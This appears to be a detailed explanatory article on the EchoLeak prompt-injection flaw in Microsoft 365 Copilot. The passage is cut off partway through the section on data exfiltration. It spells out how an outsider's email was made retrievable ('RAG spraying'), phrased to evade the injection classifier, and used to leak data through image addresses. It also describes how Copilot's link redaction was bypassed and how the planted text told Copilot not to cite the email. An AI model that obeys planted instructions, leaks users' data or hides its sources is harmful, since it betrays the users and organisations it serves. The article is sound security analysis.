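# The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711)

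## Microsoft 365 Copilot, retrieval and injected instructions

EchoLeak was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations and that answers questions from their own mail, files and chats. An outsider who sent one email to an employee could make Copilot pass that employee's private data to the outsider's server while it answered an ordinary question from the employee. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security (now Cato AI Labs, part of Cato Networks), found the flaws and reported them to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed them on its own servers in May, and they became public on 11 June 2025 under the vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-32711. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target, but the evidence for this comes from Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*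 (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, reports the company's statement that it had no evidence of attacks in the wild.

### What Copilot reads

Copilot is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. According to Ravia, this model was OpenAI's GPT-4. The model is not trained on a particular company's contracts or recent meetings, so Copilot looks up this information when a user asks a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It draws on the user's mailbox, files in OneDrive (Microsoft's cloud storage), the organisation's internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

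Copilot reaches all of this through Microsoft Graph, which Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* describes as a set of services and programming interfaces that give access to an organisation's documents, email, calendars and Teams conversations. According to Microsoft, Copilot works with the signed-in user's permissions and cannot fetch a document that the user has no right to open.

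The rule protects colleagues from one another, provided the permissions are in order. Microsoft warns that if someone keeps access to a former department's data, Copilot may include that data in its answers. The rule offers less protection against outsiders. Microsoft says it limits the damage because an attacker who manipulates Copilot can reach only what the user can reach. That is true, but a chief executive or payroll manager can reach a great deal of data. EchoLeak depended on a second gap. Users have the right to read any email delivered to their mailbox, including one from a stranger, so the permission check lets it through without assessing whether the sender can be trusted.

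### One question from start to finish

An employee might ask Copilot for the latest information on a project from Outlook, Word or a chat window. Before sending the request to the model, Copilot searches the organisation's own data for material to base the answer on. Microsoft calls this step grounding.

Retrieval is the step in which Copilot searches for stored passages relevant to the question. It matches keywords and also matches meaning, using what Microsoft calls a semantic index. The index holds a vector for each piece of text, a list of numbers that places the text as a point in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings lie close together, so the search can collect those nearest to the question. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search widens to related words such as "elated" or "amazed". The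 content that the index covers includes the user's mailbox. Outsiders do not know exactly how retrieval works, and Ravia's team did not know which program Copilot used to compute its vectors. Because the search matches meaning, a passage about a project ranks as relevant whether it comes from a colleague or from someone who wants the project's secrets.

Copilot then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives to write its answer. The employee does not see this step. The context contains Microsoft's standing instructions for the assistant, the employee's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and the retrieved passages. Ravia also lists details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. A paragraph from a board paper, a chat message from a colleague and an email from a stranger may appear one after another.

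The model generates an answer from the context one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Copilot then processes the answer further, consulting Graph and the index again, and sends it back to the application.

Copilot writes its answers in markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks stand for a link, a heading or an image, and the user's browser turns these marks into a formatted page. For an image, the answer contains only an address, and the browser immediately requests the file from the server at that address, without a click. Microsoft (2025) explains that this can leak data, because if an address contains text from the user's files, the request delivers that text to the server's owner.

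### Instructions hidden in data

A planted instruction can cause all this because Microsoft's standing instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text. Headings or symbols can mark the parts, but these marks are only more text in the stream.

Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. Microsoft distinguishes between a user prompt injection attack, in which the user types the manipulative instruction, and a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), in which the instruction is in outside content, such as a SharePoint file, that the model processes during a task. Outside Microsoft, XPIA is usually called indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line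 in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. Although the applicant never uses the recruiter's system, the line may take effect as if the recruiter had typed it.

The article's title refers to SQL injection, an older and better understood flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web page field meant for a name or an address, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never treat the visitor's input as part of it. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In *Trust No AI*, a catalogue of attacks on commercial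 assistants, Rehberger (2024) also finds no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time.

Developers can partly defend against injected instructions by training models to give priority to some parts of the context, or by marking outside text and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside the marks. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique takes the second approach. Microsoft classes it as probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not guarantee that it will fail. A rule that outside text must have no effect on the answer would not work either, because the text is put into the context to influence the answer. If a supplier writes that a delivery has moved to Thursday, the employee wants Copilot to say Thursday. For this reason, Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action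 the user did not intend.

Researchers at the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it later that year. At that stage, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which somebody else plants instructions in text that the model retrieves. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", and compared a model's processing of retrieved text to a computer running code from an unknown source. In their tests, text hidden on a web page changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They also built attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own.

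Greshake and colleagues anticipated much of EchoLeak in outline. They listed email to personal assistants among the ways to deliver an injection, described the theft of personal data by that route, and named Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products whose makers they thought were moving faster than their safeguards. Rehberger describes an attack on Copilot from February 2024, before Aim Labs' work, that was also delivered by email and that Microsoft fixed that July. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click a link.

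The problem remained unsolved in 2026. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger writing to a Copilot user cannot, but an attack counted only if it also stayed concealed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports higher average success rates without added defences, at 19.6% when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% by a heuristic check. Both studies used their own test settings, so their figures do not carry over to Copilot and its filters. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from the laboratory that found EchoLeak, gives more direct evidence on Copilot. It announced three new attack chains in December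 2026 that also take data out of Copilot without a click.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises designers to expect that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do. By August 2026, Microsoft had also given administrators a way to keep external email out of Copilot's answers entirely. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) attributes this step to concern about injections.

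### The attacker and the safeguards

An attacker needed little access to exploit EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's threat model, which sets out their assumptions about the attack, describes an attacker who wants sensitive information from the organisation's internal files or messages. The attacker has no account there, no help from an insider and no way to question Copilot, which answers only signed-in employees. The attacker can email an employee, though, and Ravia notes that the email can come from any address. Reddy and Gujral assume that the message passes the usual spam and malware filters because it is plain text without attachments.

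The victim does nothing unusual. They have Copilot switched on with access to their mail and files, and they occasionally ask it to summarise recent messages or find something out about a project. The attack depends on the victim using Copilot and on retrieval picking up the attacker's email when they do.

An outsider in this position faces two separate problems. The instructions have to reach the model, and since the outsider cannot see Copilot's answers, the data has to come back by some other road. Three of Copilot's safeguards stood in the way of one or the other, and Ravia counts a fourth that could have given the attack away:

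- The XPIA classifier, a filter that tries to detect planted instructions before the model sees them.
- Link redaction, the removal of external links and images from an answer before the user sees it.
- The content security policy, a rule sent with the Copilot web page that lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other resources.
- Source citations, the references in an answer to the emails and documents behind it.

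The EchoLeak email got past all four. Source citations would not have stopped the data from leaving, but they could have let the employee notice that a stranger's message had contributed to the answer. The attacker's text prevented this by instructing its reader never to mention the email.

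## What "zero-click" meant, and how the email reached Copilot

An attack is zero-click if it works without the victim acting on the attacker's content, such as by opening a message, clicking a link or accepting an invitation. EchoLeak met this definition in its final form, because the employee did not have to open the attacker's email and the data left without a click. But the employee did have to ask Copilot a question for which its search retrieved that email.

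Security researchers already used "zero-click" for attacks on phones. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, quotes Adir Gruss, co-founder and chief technology officer of Aim Security, calling EchoLeak "the equivalent of the 'zero click' for mobile phones". The comparison fits what the victim has to do, but it fits the timing less well. In a typical zero-click phone attack, the phone processes a message as soon as it arrives, so the attacker decides when the attack runs. With EchoLeak, the attacker decided only when to send the email, and the attack ran when the employee next asked a suitable question, which might happen within the hour or not at all.

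### What the victim still had to do

Several press accounts left out the employee's question to Copilot. Goldman's Fortune article, prepared with advance access to the findings, describes Copilot scanning the user's emails "in the background", reading the attacker's message and following its instructions. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* repeats this explanation. If it were right, Copilot could have leaked a company's files while nobody was using it.

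The technical accounts give a different sequence. In Ravia's write-up, the instructions take effect after Copilot has retrieved the email to help answer a question. Reddy and Gujral also place a question from the user between the email's arrival and the leak. Zenity Labs' post on EchoLeak gives an example in which a user asks about earnings reports and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the real company data. (Zenity sells security for AI agents and had attacked Copilot itself the year before.) The way the data left supports this sequence, because the leak happened when the user's screen displayed Copilot's answer to a question and loaded an image in it.

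Microsoft's software does process an email before anyone asks about it, because the semantic index covers the mailbox and needs a vector for each piece of text. Reporters may have been thinking of this indexing, but it only makes the text searchable. None of the technical accounts describes the language model acting on an email at that stage.

Other outlets went further than Fortune. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that hackers could have attacked "without the target user having to do anything", and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes the data leaving "without any user interaction". TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* was more accurate, with "without (almost) any user interaction". Aim Security encouraged the stronger reading. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the company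 as saying that the attack worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever". Ravia claimed only that the attack needed no *specific* user interaction. The victim had to use Copilot, but did not have to ask any particular question or do anything unusual.

The same laboratory used the word in this sense again in 2026. Simonovich calls the three ReLeak attacks zero-click, though they too depend on the user. The email sits in the inbox until the user makes a legitimate Copilot request, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

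The difference between "no interaction" and "no specific interaction" affects who was at risk. Training staff not to open suspicious messages or click on links in them would not have helped against EchoLeak. But an employee who used Copilot all day gave the attacker many more chances than one who used it once a month, and an employee who never used it gave none. The employee's question also influenced what the attacker could get, because it determined which company documents Copilot retrieved alongside the email, and only text in the context could leak. Ravia notes that the attack worked in both single exchanges and longer conversations, where the earlier questions and answers were also exposed.

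Aim's accounts differ on whether an administrator could have kept the email away from Copilot. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. On its EchoLeak landing page, Aim Security attributes the risk to Copilot's default configuration and adds that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options of this kind, which could explain the difference, since the setting may not have existed when Aim Labs found the flaw.

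Aim Labs reached the zero-click form of EchoLeak in stages. The first variant put the data in a link that the user had to click in Copilot's answer. Reddy and Gujral call this variant one-click. The next used an image that the browser loaded automatically, but it sent the data through SharePoint and worked only if the user had signed in there and accepted the attacker's invitation to a site. The last sent the data through Microsoft Teams and required no click or invitation.

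Two other attacks on Copilot also relied on a click. Rehberger describes the first, from February 2024, in *Microsoft Copilot* (2024) on his blog, Embrace The Red. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious email or document, the planted text made Copilot search for more emails and encode their contents as invisible characters in a link. The user then had to click the link. In the second attack, which Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's instructions, and Copilot carried them out without the victim typing anything.

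| Attack | What the victim does with Copilot | What the victim does with the attacker's content | Zero-click? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, link variant | Asks an ordinary question | Clicks a link in the answer | No |
| EchoLeak, SharePoint variant | Asks an ordinary question | Accepts an invitation to the attacker's site | No |
| EchoLeak, Teams variant | Asks an ordinary question | Nothing | Yes |
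| Rehberger's chain (reported February 2024, fixed July 2024) | Uses Copilot on the malicious email or document | Clicks a link in the answer | No |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Types nothing | Clicks the attacker's link | No |

SearchLeak and the Teams variant of EchoLeak each need one action from the victim, so counting actions does not distinguish them. The SearchLeak victim responds to something the attacker sent, which a cautious person might decline to do, while the EchoLeak victim asks a question for their own reasons and has no cause for suspicion. The definition covers more than clicks because of cases like the SharePoint variant, in which nobody clicked anything when the data left but the victim had already accepted something from the attacker. CVSS, the system that scores the severity of flaws, has its own metric for user interaction, and its ratings may not match this definition.

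### The claim to be first

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind, but the strength of the claim varied. In the summary of the write-up, Ravia calls it "the first known zero-click AI vulnerability". In the body, Ravia calls it, to the team's knowledge, the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application that requires no specific user interaction and causes concrete damage. The most qualified version adds that the attack relies at its core on an AI flaw and does not restrict which data the attacker can take. Ravia explains that these conditions are meant to exclude some earlier attacks in which the user had explicitly referred a chatbot to a malicious resource, and others in which the attacker could extract only very restricted data.

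Press coverage left out most of these conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens with "In a world first" and, citing the researchers, calls EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability discovered.

The strongest competitor, Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), concerned the same product and came out ten months earlier. It reports that an outsider could take control of a user's Copilot with one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, which the user did not have to open. Teams messages from outsiders worked even if the user had not accepted them. The attacker could then have Copilot search the user's mail and files and pass data out through Copilot's web searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Zenity's researchers counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot and reported that none stopped the attack. By the definition above, this was a zero-click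 attack.

Aim's two conditions separate EchoLeak from at least one of Zenity's demonstrations. Willison's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes a video from a 2024 conference presentation by Zenity's Michael Bargury, in which the leak began when the user asked Copilot to summarise an email. Hidden text in the email told Copilot to answer yes or no on whether Microsoft's earnings had passed a certain figure. A yes or no carries one bit of information, while EchoLeak could put any text from the context in the address of its image.

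The condition about the user's request is a less convincing dividing line. Zenity Labs points out that "summarize my email" is the first prompt template Microsoft suggests, and that Copilot will come across the attacker's message while carrying out that request. A person who makes it is asking Copilot to read the inbox, without singling out a malicious item. Reddy and Gujral use almost the same request as an example of the ordinary behaviour that EchoLeak relied on.

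The method of getting data out also predated EchoLeak. In 2023, Rehberger reported a similar leak through images in Bing Chat, which Embrace The Red calls "zero-click image rendering". He lists eleven products in which he found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot Chat. In these cases the final step, sending the data out, needed no click. Whether the whole attack was zero-click depends on how the planted text reached the model, for example whether the user had to open a malicious page or document.

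Outside experts therefore saw EchoLeak as a new combination of known methods. In a blog entry on the day of disclosure, Willison called it "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Zenity Labs wrote that researchers had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months, but credited EchoLeak with the first demonstrated bypass of Copilot's filter on markdown images. Neither company involved is neutral, since Zenity had a rival claim and a rival product, and Ravia's write-up ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails. Still, the evidence fits a narrow claim to be first better than the broad claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on an AI product. None of the earlier attacks described here combined an unopened email, an ordinary question on any of several subjects, a wide choice of data and no click, but Zenity's work on the same assistant counts against the broad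 claim.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak "The First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit in a Production LLM System" in the subtitle of their study. "Real-world" here means that Aim Labs demonstrated the attack on the live product that customers use, not that anyone attacked a customer. Reddy and Gujral also write that there were no confirmed real-world breaches by prompt injection before EchoLeak, but EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either.

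Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case in which somebody weaponised a prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is hard to defend, because EchoLeak qualifies only if demonstrations count, and Rehberger's chain of February 2024 had already been shown to extract sales figures and login codes from the same product, though it needed a click. Their paper is not independent evidence for the claim, since they worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments.

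### Getting the email retrieved

Delivering the email was easy, but the attacker then depended on Copilot selecting it from among the user's other mail, files and chats, and could not see whether Copilot had done so.

Zenity Labs described this difficulty in 2024. The attacker has to guess what the victim will ask, although a general idea of the question is enough. Zenity's researchers considered that very easy to guess, because many users start from Microsoft's suggested prompts. A request to summarise recent mail can bring in the attacker's message whatever its subject. A question about a project or a company policy is harder to prepare for, because the attacker's email has to resemble the question.

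Systems of this kind often measure resemblance by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b, it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

A short email has one vector, so only questions with vectors close to it will retrieve the email. An attacker could research the target and write about a subject the employee is likely to raise, but Ravia writes that this gives a relatively poor retrieval rate. His team wanted many vectors, spread widely, to match more questions. An attacker can get them by sending many emails or one very long one. Retrieval systems usually split long texts into pieces, called chunks, and compute a separate vector for each. Aim Labs chose the long email and called the technique "RAG spraying", where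 RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.

The researchers' email was divided into sections, each introduced as guidance on a different workplace subject, such as staff leave. Every section repeated the attacker's instructions, so a question on any of these subjects could lead the search to select a section containing them and add it to the model's context. According to Zenity Labs, the attack at first targeted questions about the latest earnings reports, and the researchers later extended it to other questions.

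Aim Labs also suspected that small random changes to a text, such as extra characters or letters swapped for similar-looking symbols, would shift its vector but leave it readable to a language model. If so, an attacker could scatter many altered copies of the same message across the vector space. The team tested this with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which turns text into vectors, and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy could be as low as 0.7.

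The altered copy's similarity to its original could fall to 0.7, which is lower than the program's score for two phrases with almost nothing in common, "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The result shows that a large shift is possible, but it doesn't show that such shifts are usual, because 0.7 is the lowest value the team reports, and Ravia gives neither an average nor the number of texts tested.

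The team did not use this method in EchoLeak. To place altered copies evenly, they would have needed to know how Copilot computed its vectors, which they had not learned in about three months of reverse engineering. Ravia also says that treating passages as points in a space is a simplifying assumption, since Copilot may or may not have retrieved them this way. Copilot's keyword matching would also give a section about staff leave a second way to appear in the results. Spreading the email over many ordinary subjects required no knowledge of the system, and Ravia writes that it "seems to do the trick".

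Aim Labs' evidence for this is a demonstration in which Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. The team published no retrieval rate, and Ravia does not report how many questions they tried, how many retrieved the email, or how much genuine company material competed with it in the test mailbox. The demonstration shows that the technique could work, but not how often it would have worked against a real employee.

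Covering more subjects makes an email more likely to be retrieved, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an email on one topic matches 1% of the questions an employee asks, and that Copilot retrieves the email whenever a question matches. The chance that Copilot retrieves it at least once in ten questions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the email instead covers ten topics, each matching a different 1% of questions, the chance rises to 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or about 65%. An email on one topic would need about a hundred questions to reach a similar figure.

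Sending the email to more people has a similar effect. If twenty employees each received the one-topic email and asked ten questions, the chance that Copilot retrieved it for at least one of them would be about 87%. An attacker who wanted any confidential material from a company, and didn't care whose, would not need a high success rate against any one person.

These figures assume that questions are independent and that topics do not overlap. In practice, someone who asks about a budget in the morning often asks about it again in the afternoon. The context also has limited room, so the attacker's section on staff leave may be left out if the company's real leave policy matches the question better. Both effects could lower the chance of retrieval within ten questions.

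Retrieval was only one of the steps that had to succeed. If the model followed the email's instructions only half the time, the 65% in the example would fall to about 40%. Repeated questions give the attack more chances against a model that obeys only sometimes, but they would not help against a filter that recognised the email, because it would block the same text each time.

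## Why the injection classifier let the email through

To affect an answer, the attacker's email first had to get past the XPIA classifier, which screens incoming text for planted instructions before the language model reads it. Such a classifier is a program, usually a small separate model, that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. The system treats any text that scores above a threshold set by the operator as an attack.

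Microsoft writes that its classifiers detect and block injections "at multiple layers" but doesn't list the layers. Administrators can use Microsoft Defender, the company's security suite, to see which SharePoint files Microsoft flagged for XPIA during Copilot interactions. This suggests that at least some screening happens when somebody uses Copilot, not only when a file or message arrives.

Microsoft says more about Prompt Shields, the detector it offers to other developers. Prompt Shields covers both typed and indirect injections, including indirect ones in emails. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. It only gives a verdict, so the application has to block the text or take another defensive step. In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft mentions classifiers "such as those available in Azure AI Content Safety", the service that includes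 Prompt Shields, but does not say that Copilot's XPIA filter is the same program. Test results for Prompt Shields are therefore indirect evidence about Copilot.

According to Ravia, the filter missed the EchoLeak email because the researchers phrased its instructions as if they were meant for the employee who received it. The text never mentioned an AI system, so it read like ordinary workplace guidance. Reddy and Gujral add that the filter would have flagged a message that openly gave orders to Copilot. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and Ravia does not report the email's score or describe a version that the filter caught. The researchers observed the result from outside the filter and inferred that the phrasing caused it.

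The explanation does fit how the two programs work. The classifier had to detect that an instruction was meant for a machine, whereas the language model can act on an instruction in its context regardless of whom it seems to address.

### Whether the text alone can settle it

Ravia argues that the problem is more fundamental than one badly tuned filter. People write business email largely to get others to do things, so legitimate messages are full of instructions. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) also note in *LLMail-Inject*, a study of a public contest in attacking an email assistant, that coworkers' real emails routinely include requests to send a report or forward a message. A filter that flagged every instruction would flag much of the mailbox.

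Malicious instructions can concern any topic and take any tone, phrasing or language, so a list of suspicious expressions will not cover them. A classifier has to learn to recognize them from examples, but Ravia writes that good datasets of real-world injections are scarce. He concludes that detecting an email like his team's is "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

The shortage of examples is the part of this argument most likely to weaken over time. Abdelnabi and colleagues have since released 208,095 distinct prompts from their contest, although these come from competitors attacking a simulated assistant, not from criminals. But more examples help less when the same words can be innocent or malicious. A request to send the quarterly figures to a certain address is routine from the finance director but an attempted theft from a stranger.

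Ravia's concession in brackets matters because a filter can use more than the words of an email. The system that holds the email also has a record of who sent it and what the user has just asked. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that detectors should determine whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action. For example, Copilot does not need to contact an outside server to summarize recent mail.

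Ravia also believes the EchoLeak text contained a warning sign, since it called for information from outside the email. A filter trained on that sign might have caught the email, but might also have flagged one from a supplier asking a customer to check an invoice against their own records. Aim Security sold a guardrail based on its findings, so it had a commercial interest in the claim that better detection was possible.

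Willison was not surprised that the researchers defeated the classifier. He attributes prompt injection to the model's inability to consider where its tokens came from. That inability does not rule out better filters, because a separate program could check the sender before the text enters the context. In July 2025, after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft called guaranteed detection "still an open research challenge".

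### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate filter has trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an organisation receives a million emails and 10 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones. The results are:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10 true alarms.
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

The filter correctly passes 99.9% of genuine emails, but only about one alarm in a hundred is a real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify 999,990 of every million emails correctly.

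The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but more attacks then get through. How high to set it depends on what happens to a flagged email. If Copilot only leaves the email out of its context, its answer may lack something relevant, perhaps without the user noticing. A false alarm does more harm if the system withholds the email itself.

Microsoft began to do the latter in 2026 with a Defender filter that, it says, isolates emails containing malicious AI instructions before delivery. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the filter would classify such emails as high-confidence phishing, quarantine the high-confidence threats automatically and be on by default for eligible customers. The preview began in July, and Microsoft moved the general release from September to October. At the invented rates above, a filter of this type would withhold about 1,000 genuine emails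 in every million.

### How well detectors do on email

LLMail-Inject, a contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues studied, gives the closest measurements. Microsoft researchers helped organise it, and its main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, was under way when Aim Labs reported EchoLeak. Each competitor wrote an email to a simulated assistant. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as to summarise recent messages. The competitor won if the assistant retrieved the email, the detectors did not flag it, and the assistant sent a specified message that the user had not requested.

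Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, fewer than 1% of which completed every step. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which steps had worked. A stranger emailing a Copilot user gets no such feedback, but an attacker could first test emails on their own Copilot account.

The organisers tested three kinds of detector. One, which the paper calls Prompt Shield, is a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production. Another, TaskTracker, compares a language model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text and looks for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task. The third, the LLM judge, is a language model asked directly whether an email contains an injection. After the contest, the organisers reran the detectors on the emails that had made the assistant call its email tool (25,323 from the first phase and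 3,688 from the second) and on 1,000 genuine emails from Enron, whose staff mail is a standard research collection.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase | Enron emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier (two versions) | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
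| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The text classifier raised no false alarms on the 1,000 emails in the Enron sample but missed between a third and more than half of the attacks. If Copilot's filter struck a similar balance, it could easily have let through an email that read like routine guidance. Because the sample was small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in a million emails.

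The judge caught nearly every attack, which supports Ravia's concession that detection is possible. But it flagged one genuine email in 20 and needs far more computation than a small classifier. Using all the detectors together raised the share of first-phase attacks caught to 99.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for deployment without further calibration. The table's columns may reflect different settings, because the organisers set the threshold at 0.99 for the classifier and TaskTracker when they replayed the attacks, but kept the contest's thresholds for the Enron test.

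The text classifier did worse in the second phase, where the organisers blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, found a similar drop with a simple classifier of their own. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. When they mixed the contest's emails at random and held some back for testing, their classifier scored 0.82 at predicting which submissions would get past the defences. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, it scored 0.46. A filter in daily use likewise always has to judge new attacks after learning from old ones.

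The same researchers tried to reduce false alarms by also training their classifier on harmless texts that resemble attacks. The share of such texts it wrongly flagged in a test set fell from 65.2% to 0.6%, while its F1 on a separate benchmark of attacks fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. But the improvement may not carry over to other mail, since the added texts and the test texts came from the same collection. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that this remedy nearly eliminated false alarms on harmless texts written for the purpose, but left many on texts from public sources. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on its standard test and still flagged about a third of the public texts. Shire and Kim had chosen public texts close to security topics, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary mail.

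Detection rates also change sharply with the form of the text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on simulated records like those an AI agent reads while it works, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. Liu set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, then counted the attacks it caught. The best detector on BIPIA, an older benchmark that includes emails, had trained on complete BIPIA examples. It caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. A detector trained on material resembling an agent's records, with no attacks from the tests in its training data, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on another agent benchmark. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Dingeto and Leeney, who work for a software vendor and were testing their own filter, likewise attribute the weakness of open-source filters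 to training on chat instead of the content that agents read.

False-alarm rates can vary just as much. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests detectors on long inputs, the false-alarm rates of nine detectors ranged from 0% to 100% on an email-summary task. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 95% of the harmless inputs in that task, but at most 0.6% of harmless agent records in Liu's tests at its default threshold. A detector with a low false-alarm rate in one test may still have a high one on an organisation's own mail.

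Liu's results suggest that a detector can work well if its training data matches what it has to screen, but at his standard of 1% false alarms it would still wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless emails. His tests also used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts the text to a particular detector would lower the detection rates. Liu therefore treats his detection rates as upper limits and recommends combining detectors with defences that restrict what the rest of the system can do.

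## How the data left: link redaction and content security policy

Once the attacker's email was in the context, it could influence Copilot's answer, but that answer went only to the employee, who already had the right to read any confidential data in it. To steal the data, the attacker needed the answer to cause something that an outside server could observe.

Copilot offered few obvious ways for data to leave. Reddy and Gujral point out that it could not send email on its own. Microsoft requires the user to start or approve any action that could send content out, and says that it removes "unnecessary data egress mechanisms" (routes by which data could leave). But Copilot displayed its answers as formatted pages, which can contain web addresses that the browser contacts.

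A web address names a server and can carry other text, such as a file path or a search term. The browser sends this text to the server in its request, and servers commonly log the requests they receive. Microsoft lists three places where an attacker can put stolen data: the path, the parameters (values added at the end of an address) and the subdomain (a name placed in front of the main domain name). The data may also be encoded in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

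Suppose the attacker owns the server attacker.example, and the context contains a memo about closing the Leeds office in March. The email gives an address on that server and asks its reader to complete it with the most sensitive information available. The model writes an address ending in "Leeds-office-closes-in-March". A request for that address puts those words in the attacker's log, even though the server has no page with that name.

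### A filter that recognised one kind of link

Aim Labs first tried an ordinary link, which the employee would have to click. Link redaction was meant to prevent this by removing links to outside sites from the answer while leaving links to internal pages.

Copilot appears to have gained this safeguard, or a stricter version of it, in 2024. Rehberger's attack that year depended on a clickable link. By August, he had reported on Embrace The Red that Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links some months earlier, though Microsoft did not answer when he asked how it had fixed the flaw.

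Zenity Labs' *Outsmarting Copilot* describes how Copilot redacted links by replacing them with a notice that it had removed them to protect the user's privacy. Redaction failed when a Zenity researcher asked for a link in Russian. Copilot printed the notice in Russian and attached the outside address to it, so clicking the notice opened the outside site. The Russian notice suggests that the model wrote at least some of these notices. The researcher typed the requests directly and usually needed three or more messages, so the method would not have worked easily in an email from a stranger. Zenity reported the method to Microsoft on 1 July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

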